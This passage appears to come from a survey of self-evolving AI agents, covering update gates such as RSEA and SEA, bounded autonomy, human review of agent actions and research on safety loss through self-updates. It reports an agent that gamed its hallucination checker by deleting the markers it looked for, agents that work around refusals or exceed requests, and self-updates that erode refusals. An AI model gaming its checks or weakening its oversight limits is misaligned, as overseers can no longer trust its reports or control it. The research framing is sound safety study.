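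With models from 2024 and early 2025, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it attempted, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%. Versions that lacked either the archive or the self-improvement did worse. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The Polyglot result also shows why a winning score should be checked on more tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, over seven points more than on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The highest of many scores on the same 50 tasks will usually include some luck. Tests on unfamiliar tasks suggest that much of the gain was still real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the starting agent's score, though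 the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in these agents, but one did game its evaluation. In a side experiment, they used the method to reduce hallucination, in this case an agent's false claims that it had used a tool. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone. Denying the agent access to the scorer would have prevented this.

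The agents could not change how the archive worked or how the program picked parents. Later systems relaxed or refined this arrangement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's descendants are as a group.

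### How repeated testing lets bad updates through

Suppose a gate has a 5% chance of accepting an update that does nothing. If an agent submits 20 worthless updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

With 100 such updates, the chance that at least one passes by luck is more than 99%. Each test works as designed, but a self-evolving agent can keep proposing updates until one passes.

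Luck also inflates the score of whichever change tests best. Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks and tries 20 changes that make no difference, testing each on 50 tasks. The scores will typically vary by about seven points either way, and the highest will be about 63% on average. A designer who looked only at that score would think the agent had improved by about 13 points.

A single test can go wrong in a similar way if someone keeps checking the results. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns that repeating a fixed-size test as results arrive, and stopping at the first success, produces too many false positives. In a standard calculation for normally distributed data, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false positive to about 14%.

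A designer who knows that there will be 20 updates can keep the chance of any error below 5% by allowing each update a false-acceptance rate of 0.25%. But a self-evolving agent has no fixed number of updates. Designers have responded in two ways, by testing on tasks that the agent has not seen and by spreading a fixed allowance for error over an unlimited series of tests.

### Held-out selection

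A held-out test uses tasks whose content and results the agent does not see while it makes updates. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, a system built around this test. The language model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites three sets of notes: a general strategy, a list of reusable skills and a playbook of procedures.

The researchers divide the tasks into practice, validation and final test sets. In each generation, the agent attempts the practice tasks and rewrites its notes based on the results. A program then scores the new notes on the validation tasks. If they do at least as well as the current notes, the agent continues from them. But the program saves them as the best version only if they beat every earlier version, including the agent with no notes. If no notes beat that starting point, the agent stays as it was.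 Like the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine, these rules give the agent some freedom to explore without lowering the standard for what it finally uses.

Nguyen and colleagues compared RSEA with ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and acting, and with other methods that change an agent's prompt. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and a 30-billion-parameter model on WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores how well a purchase matches a request.

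| Method | Check before keeping a change | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Makes no changes | 64.6% | 0.429 |
| GEPA | Compares candidates on small validation samples | 63.9% | 0.415 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | None | 65.4% | 0.460 |
| ACE | Validation score, ties allowed | 66.9% | 0.453 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | None | 70.7% | 0.136 |
| RSEA | Strict improvement on validation tasks | 69.3% | 0.437 |

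On WebShop, every set of notes that RSEA wrote lowered its validation score, so the gate rejected them all and the agent ran as plain ReAct. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites a page of notes as it works and has no such gate, did best on the household tasks but scored two thirds lower than ReAct on WebShop. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more for reliability than the kind of notes an agent keeps.

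Their own results only partly support this. Agent Workflow Memory has no gate either, and it had the best WebShop score. In a separate experiment on ALFWorld, the researchers removed RSEA's gate, so it chose notes by how well they worked on the practice tasks. It completed 100% of those tasks but only 66.7% of the test tasks, compared with 67.3% for RSEA with its gate. The gate therefore prevented a far too optimistic estimate of the agent's performance but did little to improve the agent. Running RSEA without its gate on WebShop would have tested the claim better, because the gate had bad updates to stop there, but Nguyen and colleagues ran this comparison only on ALFWorld.

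They also acknowledge that a small validation set weakens the protection. For ALFWorld, practice and validation together had 30 tasks. Suppose 15 were for validation, and an agent had a 65% chance of completing each one. New notes that made no difference would then beat the old score about 42% of the time. The gate guarantees that the saved version did better on those tasks, but over many generations it will save some versions that did better only by luck.

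### Betting against an update

SEA, a system from JPMorgan Chase, is meant to limit that kind of luck no matter how many updates are made. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent built in layers. The base language model is frozen. A small "steering adapter" chooses among short instructions, such as "smallest diff", by adjusting the probability of each. The harness around the model can also change, and a controller outside the agent decides which changes to accept. The controller records each decision in a certificate, along with the measurements and the amount of error allowance it used.

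The certificates are "anytime-valid", meaning that the error rate holds no matter when the controller stops testing. The mathematics is easiest to follow as a bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the update is an improvement. The rules make the game fair or unfavourable as long as the update is worthless, so the gambler cannot expect to make money from a bad update. If $E_t$ is the gambler's money after $t$ results, Ville's inequality gives

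$$\Pr\left(E_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\delta} \text{ for some } t\right) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. If it were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching £20 and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a game with no favourable bets. The limit applies to the whole sequence of bets, so the controller can check the gambler's total after each result and stop at any point.

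Suppose the shop is testing the lesson "explain the policy earlier". The current and updated agents answer the same practice complaint, and a manager who doesn't know which is which picks the better reply. The gambler bets half their money on the updated agent each round. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it, so if wins and losses are equally likely, the money stays the same on average. Eight wins in a row turn the £1 into £25.63, and the gate accepts the lesson. Eleven wins and two losses would also be enough, at £21.62, but nine wins and one loss would not, at £19.22.

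### Spending an error budget

The controller gives each update in a series a share of the total error budget, and the shares must add up to no more than the total. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple schedule: half of the budget for the first update, a quarter for the next, and so on. Their sum never exceeds the total, but the shares shrink very fast.

SEA's shares shrink more slowly. The $k$-th test gets

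$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{3.39\, k \ln^2(k+1)},$$

where $\delta_0$ is the total budget, 5% by default, and the constant 3.39 makes the shares add up to exactly that. The constant is easy to get wrong. Sengupta notes that using 2, the obvious choice, would overspend the budget by 69% without any visible sign of a problem.

In the shop's betting game, the two schedules would require the following unbroken runs of wins before the gate accepted an update.

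| Update tested | Share if each is half the last | Wins needed | SEA's share | Wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 10 | 3.1% | 9 |
| 5th | 0.16% | 16 | 0.09% | 18 |
| 20th | 0.000005% | 42 | 0.008% | 24 |
| 100th | almost zero | 179 | 0.0007% | 30 |

A test uses up its share whether or not the update passes, so an agent that makes many poor proposals makes it harder for its later, better ones to pass. Sengupta accepts this drawback to get a guarantee that covers the agent's whole life, because an accepted edit is a lasting commitment. The Statistical Gödel Machine, the 2025 system on which SEA's gate builds, used a similar schedule but had to fix the number of updates in advance.

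### What SEA's guarantee assumes

SEA's gate for harness edits runs the current and edited agents on the same tasks with matching random settings. It calculates a lower bound on the edit's average gain, then subtracts a correction for how far the edit changes the distribution of scores. It accepts the edit if the result is above a small negative tolerance, by default −0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate can therefore accept edits that make the agent slightly worse, and ten of them could lower the average score by 0.2 even with no statistical errors.

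The guarantee also rests on several assumptions.

- Given everything that has happened so far, a worthless update must have no better than even odds in the next comparison. An agent that has already learned from the test tasks breaks this condition. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which certifies revisions that an AI proposes to a system's formal rules, guards against the problem by choosing a candidate, fixing its share of the error budget, and only then starting to collect the results that count.
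- The designer must know how strongly a change to the agent alters the data it meets, as happens when the shop's agent starts refunding everybody. Sengupta sets the strength of this effect to 0.1 by default and concedes that no method can estimate it during operation with a guarantee.
- SEA widens its margin of error if the current agent's scores are drifting, but researchers derived the test for drift for changes that the agent did not cause.

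Other researchers have proved each statistical component, but Sengupta acknowledges that it is still an open conjecture whether the guarantee survives when an agent generates its own data and proposals. Ville's inequality is proven, but a self-evolving agent may not meet the betting conditions it assumes.

### What happened when SEA ran

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. With GPT-5.5 as its base model, the agent solved 29 tasks using the scaffolding without any of SEA's algorithms, and 34 with all of them on. With GLM 5.2, it solved 24 without the algorithms and 28 with them.

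However, the full suite did not include the gate for harness edits. Sengupta had switched it off because one round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for everything else. When the gate ran on its own, the agent solved 36 tasks, the best result in the study, but according to the logs the gate had accepted no edits. The agent was therefore the same as the control, yet it solved seven more tasks. That difference is larger than the five-task gain Sengupta attributes to the whole suite. With one run per configuration, that gain could be chance.

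Judging by SEA's formula and default settings, the gate probably accepted nothing because it required too large a gain. Even if the first edit had run on all 52 tasks, its average score would have had to beat the current agent's by about 0.51. Counting each solved task as one point, an agent that already solves 29 of 52 tasks can gain at most 0.44, so even a perfect edit would have failed. The gate would need nearly 1,000 tasks to accept a first edit with an average gain of 0.1. The experiments therefore show that the gate can refuse updates, but not that it can tell good ones from bad.

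A simpler test in SEA did catch a plausible mistake. About half of the repairs that the models suggested could not be applied to the code. Most of these had targeted code that an earlier repair had already replaced, but the obvious explanation was that the models had copied stray symbols along with the code. A programmer would probably have added a step to strip the symbols out. SEA tried that step on 34 recorded failures and rejected it because it fixed none of them. The test needed only a record of past failures and a program to try the proposed fix on them, without elaborate statistics, though this evidence comes from a single case.

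### A pass covers only what the test measured

Statistical tests can reduce the risk of approving an update that scored well by luck, but they can't correct a poor choice of what to measure. If the shop scored updates by star ratings, its worst lesson, "when a customer is unhappy, grant a refund", would pass all of these tests. A larger held-out test would make its approval more certain, and a certificate would correctly record strong evidence of improvement in ratings. Even Schmidhuber's machine would adopt the rule if its utility function counted stars and it found the required proof.

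An average can also hide a decline in one category. RSEA's saved notes raised overall performance on ALFWorld, and success at examining objects rose from 6.7% to 26.7% after the agent learned to switch on the desk lamp first. But success at cleaning tasks fell from 80.0% to 73.5%. A gate that tests only overall performance accepts this update, which may be fine for a simulated household but not if the weaker category is, say, checking for allergies.

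The shop can test for harm separately. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) requires that a cautious estimate of an edit's improvement be high enough and that a cautious estimate of what the agent loses be low enough. The shop could likewise require that a lesson raise ratings without increasing the number of refunds outside its policy. It would have to think of tracking those refunds first, and the added test would need its own share of the error budget.

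Testing for rare harms takes a lot of evidence. Suppose the shop wants to be confident that an update causes a serious mistake in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, 3,000 trial conversations would still contain no mistakes about 5% of the time. So the shop needs about 3,000 clean trials for a single update at the 5% level, and about 9,400 for the 20th update at the stricter level set by SEA's schedule. If people have to grade the trials, testing soon becomes too expensive. *Optimal Labelling Designs* proposes that a model compare the old and new versions on every prompt and help choose which ones people should label. This reduces the work, but people still have to decide whether the update passes because the model's judgments are imperfect.

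An update can also be good for one purpose and bad for another. Chen and colleagues separate usefulness from permission, and they also distinguish permission to store something from the authority to let it influence a later decision. The lesson "offer a replacement before a refund" might pass every test on complaints about kettles. If the harness then loads it into conversations about faulty heaters, the agent may send out another dangerous product when it should be recalling the first. The lesson's text has not changed, so a gate that checks only new updates would not test it again.

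Chen and colleagues therefore want a safety check when the agent saves an update and again when it reuses it. The shop could store each lesson with the products, tasks and permissions that its test covered, and have the harness block it everywhere else until it passes a new test. A change in the shop's policy or customers can also make an old test result invalid. Within those limits, the agent could use an approved lesson any number of times, but somebody other than the agent would have to decide when two situations are similar enough for the same lesson to apply.

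## The case for limiting autonomy

Divided roles, a fixed core and tests on updates all leave some decisions to judgment, such as whether a lesson about kettles also applies to heaters. Some researchers conclude that no internal structure yet makes a fully autonomous agent trustworthy. They treat the degree of autonomy as a design choice, like the choice of model or tools. They favour bounded autonomy, in which an agent acts alone within limits people set in advance and stops or asks when it reaches them.

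### Two arguments against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as they hand more control to AI agents. They rank agents on five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it picks tools, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

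Mitchell and colleagues considered how autonomy affects 14 values, drawing on research papers, surveys and product marketing. More autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient, but they also pose greater risks to safety, privacy and security. The researchers worry most about full autonomy, where an agent can write and run its own code. When developers write all the code an agent can run, they can block dangerous actions, such as messaging outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can act in ways they did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, so they recommend stopping at semi-autonomous agents. Their analysis is qualitative and doesn't measure how much risk each level of autonomy adds.

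The paper defines full autonomy in two ways, and its conclusion rules out more agents under one definition than the other. Its scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include Voyager and most coding agents. Its text defines full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under the narrower definition, an agent that rewrites its harness within the limits of a well-enforced fixed core is only semi-autonomous, so the argument applies mainly to agents that can also rewrite their constraints.

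Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human control, but it also shows that a person needs a second source of information, because an officer who saw only the faulty display would have had little reason to doubt it.

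Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, make a more provisional case. They say autonomous agents still invent facts, misread vague instructions and leave it unclear who is legally responsible for harm. They want people to stay involved by answering questions, correcting errors and taking over when the stakes are high. They express the trade-off as

$$U = V \cdot S - C_h - C_e,$$

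where $V$ is the value of a completed task, $S$ the success rate, $C_h$ the cost of human involvement and $C_e$ the cost of errors. The best level of involvement is the one that makes $U$ largest.

Suppose bad refunds cost the shop £1,000 a week, £800 of it on refunds above £100. An employee can check the large refunds for £150 a week or every conversation for £3,000. If the employee catches nine in ten of the bad large refunds, checking those saves £720 a week. Checking every conversation can't save more than £1,000, which is less than it costs.

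Zou, Huang and colleagues expect the best level of human involvement to fall as AI improves, but Mitchell and colleagues think people should always keep some control, even over a system with human-level general intelligence. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, because it works only if someone can quantify the harm from every error, including irreversible ones.

### Power grids, robots, supercomputers and networks

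*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) surveys research on agents in four engineering fields. It assesses each system on safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and security, and examines where in each field an agent's interpretation has real consequences.

| Field | Where a decision takes effect | How designers limit the agent | What remains uncertain |
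|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | A calculation leads to a change in the grid | Agents advise human dispatchers, leave calculations to trusted software, or try changes in a sandbox | Behaviour in rare emergencies, when even correct advice may come too late |
| Vehicles, robots and drones | A plan becomes movement | A filter blocks unsafe commands, or a verified controller takes over | How often the planner proposes unsafe moves |
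| High-performance computing | Detection of a fault leads to a repair | People supervise repairs, and the system can return to saved states | Data corruption that saved states and self-repair do not catch |
| Communication networks | An operator's request becomes network settings | Software translates the request into a structured form before applying it | Whether the translated request is safe, authorised and complete |

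Al-Refai and colleagues found that bounded autonomy was the most credible pattern in all four fields. In each field, the model interprets and plans, while a component that is easier to verify carries out the action or can stop it. They conclude that unrestricted autonomy is not currently viable in any critical infrastructure. They regard the agreement between four separate engineering communities as their strongest evidence.

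That agreement is weaker than it looks, because engineers in safety-critical fields have good reasons to build limited systems whether or not unlimited ones would work. The survey does not compare bounded and fully autonomous agents on the same tasks. Its evidence on high-performance computing mostly concerns recovery from hardware faults, which has little bearing on how much freedom an agent should have. The survey does show a lack of evidence for full autonomy. Apart from frameworks built for evaluation, no system did well on more than two or three of the five dimensions. In a power grid, where the designer has to show that a system is safe, this lack of evidence is reason enough to limit the system's autonomy.

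More risk is acceptable in a shop than in a power grid. Syed and colleagues propose four tiers based on the consequences of failure. The lowest covers information that people can easily verify, and the highest covers irreversible harm in areas such as healthcare. They put managing financial accounts in the second-highest tier, where harm is serious but recoverable. A refund agent probably belongs there too, though many of its actions, such as looking up an order, carry almost no risk.

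### How AgentRunner matches checks to risk

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, apply this idea to single tasks. Their system, AgentRunner, operates on a commercial platform that helps chain businesses manage schedules, training and other work. It gives each task a risk score,

$$R = 0.35\,o + 0.25\,n + 0.25\,d + 0.15\,h.$$

Here $o$ is the severity of the operation: 0 for reading data, 0.3 for a single change, 0.7 for a batch of changes and up to 1 for the most severe. The variable $n$ is the number of affected items, scaled from 0 to 1, and $d$ is 1 if the task crosses a boundary between brands or locations and 0 otherwise. The variable $h$ is the failure rate of similar tasks over the past 30 days. Pan and Hou set the weights using 120 expert-labelled tasks.

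The score helps to decide which of three tiers handles the task.

1. An orchestrator, which is a model that cannot use tools, estimates the risk and picks a tier. Light is for simple queries, Standard for changes to data, and Full for batch changes and other high-impact work.
2. A worker model plans the task. In the Standard and Full tiers, a critic (a separate model call with more cautious instructions) can approve the plan, reject it, send it back for revision, ask the user or request a higher tier.
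3. Every tool call goes through a gateway outside the models. The gateway checks the call's format, the user's permissions, which brand and location the call affects, its risk, and whether it repeats an earlier call. If the risk is medium or high, the gateway halts the task until a person confirms it, even if the system restarts in the meantime.
4. In the Full tier, a verifier compares the result with criteria set beforehand. If the task has failed, another model proposes a repair, up to a fixed number of attempts.

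A task moves up a tier if, for example, the worker tries to change data during what began as a query, and the worker cannot move it back down.

In the shop, refunding one cracked kettle would score about 0.12 if a tenth of similar tasks had failed. That is below the 0.25 limit for the Light tier, but a refund changes data, so it goes to Standard. Refunding everyone who bought a faulty heater from either of the shop's two brands would score about 0.73, with $n = 0.8$ and $h = 0.2$, which is above the 0.60 threshold for Full. However, Pan and Hou's printed formula for choosing a tier assigns every action that changes data to Standard, even if its score is high. This contradicts their description, which anyone copying the design should follow instead.

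Pan and Hou compared several configurations on 537 tasks from four weeks of the platform's use.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Unreviewed high-risk operations | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no checks | 62.4% | 12.8% | 18.5 s | $0.042 |
| Every check on every task | 85.2% | 0.6% | 42.1 s | $0.098 |
| Tiers without the critic | 79.3% | 6.3% | 20.8 s | $0.039 |
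| AgentRunner | 88.9% | 0.5% | 22.4 s | $0.041 |

AgentRunner completed far more tasks than the unchecked agent at about the same speed and cost. It also completed more than the configuration that checked everything, and Pan and Hou attribute this difference to timeouts and needless interruptions on simple tasks.

The safety result is harder to interpret because it counts high-risk operations that went ahead without review. Adding a reviewer lowers that count almost automatically, whether or not the reviewer prevents any harm. The tiers may also let through more than they should. Pan and Hou report that 54.7% of tasks stayed in the Light tier, but only 40.2% were information queries. If both figures cover the same tasks, some changes must have skipped the critic, even if every complex task across brands or locations only read data. All the results come from the system's own developers, who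 do not report how often people refused the requests the gateway sent them.

### How well people review an agent's actions

The last safeguard in AgentRunner is a person who reads a request and decides whether to allow it. Measurements suggest that people often do this badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

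Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where their own files were not at risk, and they might have been more careful with their own projects. But the gap is very large, and it is consistent with Anthropic's usage data, which shows that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that people were careless.

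Fatigue explains part of the problem. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. But even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so asking people less often would not be enough.

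Many permission requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any command.

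Even careful reviewers may disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement was only moderate, with a score of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A shop therefore needs to tell its reviewers what counts as a bad refund before it can measure how many they catch.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2025 paper against full autonomy, argues that the problem gets worse with time. People who cannot keep up with an agent's output take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also get less practice at the work they are supposed to check. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator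 is to take over when it fails.

### Fewer approvals and more useful ones

These findings are strong evidence against asking a person to approve every step, but much weaker evidence against bounded autonomy, because many limits don't need a reviewer. For example, the shop's payment service refuses refunds after 30 days, and this limit holds even when staff are tired. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, so that people review only the rest. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it.

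People may also judge larger decisions better than small ones. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This doesn't prove that they review plans better, since a user may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem. But a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve. The shop could show a manager the total cost of a batch of refunds, the reasons for them, and delivery dates from the shop's own records, then ask for one decision instead of 200.

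Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want developers to add pauses at important points and help people catch up on what an agent has done. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and keep them practising their skills, but they do not test any of these measures. In the earlier refund example, the employee's check paid for itself because it caught nine in ten bad refunds. If it caught only 13.6% of them, it would save about £109 and cost £150, so the shop should test its reviewers with planted examples before relying on them.

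A person can also supervise an agent without approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupt it more often. This saves effort, but it works only if the user notices a problem in time. Refusing a request may not stop the agent, because agents usually look for another way to finish a task. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

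The other main objection is that limits make agents less useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that nobody can give an agent a large task and leave it to work if it needs approval for every command and file change. A sandbox avoids the interruptions, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who used the automated classifier completed about 25% more code changes, although those who chose it may already have been more productive.

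Zou, Huang and colleagues reply that an agent can do most of a task alone and involve people only at critical points. AgentRunner's results support this view, since AgentRunner took only about four seconds longer per task than the unchecked agent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense if such changes are rare and the reviewer has time to investigate them.

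### Limits on acting and limits on self-change

A designer can limit what an agent does without limiting what it changes in itself, or the reverse. The shop could let its agent rewrite its memory freely but require approval for any refund above £20, or it could freeze the agent's memory and let it refund any amount. The five levels in the 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues do not separate these choices, so an agent that writes a script to sort a spreadsheet is on the same level as one that rewrites its own harness.

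After a task, one of AgentRunner's components looks for lessons and drafts new skills, but a person has to approve each draft. AgentRunner is therefore not a self-evolving agent under the strict definition. Pan and Hou do not report how many drafts people approved or whether the new skills helped.

The separate rule matters because AgentRunner's risk score would be far too low for a harmful lesson. Saving "when a customer is unhappy, grant a refund" is one change to one file, so it would score about the same as refunding one kettle, yet it could affect every later conversation. A risk score for updates would need to reflect how many future decisions an update can influence and how hard the update is to remove.

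Limits on action still reduce the harm an agent can do after learning a bad lesson, but they have to cover the total as well as each case. An agent that handles 500 conversations a week and may refund £20 in each could give away £10,000 a week without asking anyone. Limits on self-change don't prevent mistakes the agent already makes, such as the AutoGPT agent's deletion of a machine's logs.

An agent that changes itself can also weaken the limits on its actions. AgentRunner's score depends partly on how often similar tasks have failed, so an agent that could edit those records could reduce the checks on itself. Both the limits and the records used for scoring belong in the fixed core.

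Al-Refai and colleagues suggest giving an agent more authority gradually as it performs well, and withdrawing it when the agent leaves the conditions in which people tested it. Updating a self-evolving agent can take it outside those conditions, because the good record belongs to the earlier version. If the shop's agent earned a £100 refund limit over three months and then rewrote its rules for judging complaints, the shop should return the limit to £20 until the new version has its own record.

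## Do agents become less safe through their own updates?

Resetting an agent's refund limit to £20 after it rewrites its own rules makes sense only if rewriting can make the agent less safe. Three groups of researchers have found that it can, even when the agent learns from harmless work and nobody attacks it. But their experiments measure different things, and the group with the most striking result deliberately searched for failures, so its figures don't show how common failures are.

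Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this kind of decline "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They studied updates to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. In most experiments, they gave an agent the same harmful requests before and after it had improved itself at ordinary tasks. The table gives a main result for each kind of update and the effect of any fix they tried.

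| Update | System | What the test counted | Before | After | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero (smaller general version) | Safe responses to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Weights | SEAgent | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | None reported |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools | An agent using Qwen3-235B | Refusals to adopt projects with hidden malicious code | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
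| Workflow | AFlow | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

### Retraining on harmless problems

In Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and trains on the results, while a program checks the answers by running the code. Shao and colleagues tested four versions, all based on Qwen2.5 models, with 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The share of safe responses fell in all four, by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The two versions that specialise in code had refused about 32% of requests for malicious software before the training. Afterwards, one refused 5.0% and the other 0.6%. When the researchers repeated the training on two of the models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

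The problems that the models set themselves contained nothing harmful. To look for another cause, Shao and colleagues took the correct solutions from one model's training and used them to fine-tune the original model directly. The model originally gave safe responses to 70.5% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 63.5% after Absolute-Zero's own training and only 52.25% after direct fine-tuning. The team suspects that pressure to do well at a task overwrites a model's safety training, which other researchers have also seen when people fine-tune models on harmless data.

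A further round of training on 1,000 pairs of responses, which taught the model to prefer safe behaviour, restored nearly three quarters of what it had lost on HarmBench. But the pairs came from outside the agent, so using them makes the agent less self-sufficient.

SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases, and its rate of unsafe actions rose in eight of the ten categories. For phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. For CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep software out, it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%.

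Some of the overall rise could reflect greater skill. SEAgent's success rate on harmless tasks in an image editor rose from 23.1% to 42.3%, and an agent that is better at using software will also complete more of the harmful tasks it attempts. But Shao and colleagues also measured how often the agent set out to do something unsafe, and that rate rose in most categories too. In one case, a user wanted to frighten people on social media by inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video. The original agent refused, but the retrained one went ahead.

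### Memories that teach an agent to comply

SE-Agent, a different system from SEAgent, keeps notes on strategies from its earlier attempts at a task and doesn't change the model's weights. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B on 50 software repairs over three rounds, and the share it solved rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. Without its notes, the agent refused all but one. With the notes, it refused just over half, and its attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that an agent carries out) rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

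The fix was a line in the prompt telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. This cut the attack success rate to 13.1% without affecting how many repairs the agent completed, but the agent still refused far fewer requests than it had without any memories.

A second experiment on memory resembles the case of the shop's refund agent. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a new query and records of past actions and the ratings they had earned. Without the records, none of the seven models tested did anything unsafe. With them, in one full run, the models made the unsafe choice in 191 of 280 trials. This happened in 63 of 70 customer service trials but only 22 of 70 in finance, where Shao and colleagues think the higher stakes made the models more careful. One agent issued a refund when asked what the exchange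 policy was.

The models also differed widely. GPT-5 made the unsafe choice in 14 of its 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. When a user reported a gunshot wound, Gemini offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing, because such advice had earned high ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that sending people to hospital had earned low ratings, but told the user to go anyway.

These rates don't show what an agent would learn by itself, because the researchers wrote the records to make the bad choice look successful. So they also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built its own memory. It behaved safely until round 60, when its performance on the safety test collapsed. The researchers found in the logs that shortly before this, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The test had only ten queries, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact timing.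 But if one conversation can change an agent this much, a shop that tests its agent every month could miss the change for weeks.

### New tools and rearranged steps

The evidence on tools is weaker. In 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless task, for which it could write a tool, and then a similar task in which a flaw in the tool could cause harm. For example, a tool that unpacks archives may work well until somebody supplies an archive that overwrites system files. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. But Shao and colleagues did not compare them with agents that write new code each time, so the results show that agents write and use tools carelessly, but not whether saving the tools makes them more careless.

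An agent can also adopt tools from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3%. It refused 69.0% when instructed to assess each project's safety first, so it could detect many of the dangers but rarely checked for them without being told to.

AFlow rearranges an agent's steps to get better scores. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on short programming problems. The best workflow it found makes three separate attempts at a problem and then selects one, which raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%. The attack success rate on requests for malicious code also rose, from 54.4% to 83.1%, even though nothing about the workflow looks dangerous. The researchers found that the selection step could favour a more detailed answer, which can be more harmful when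 the request is malicious.

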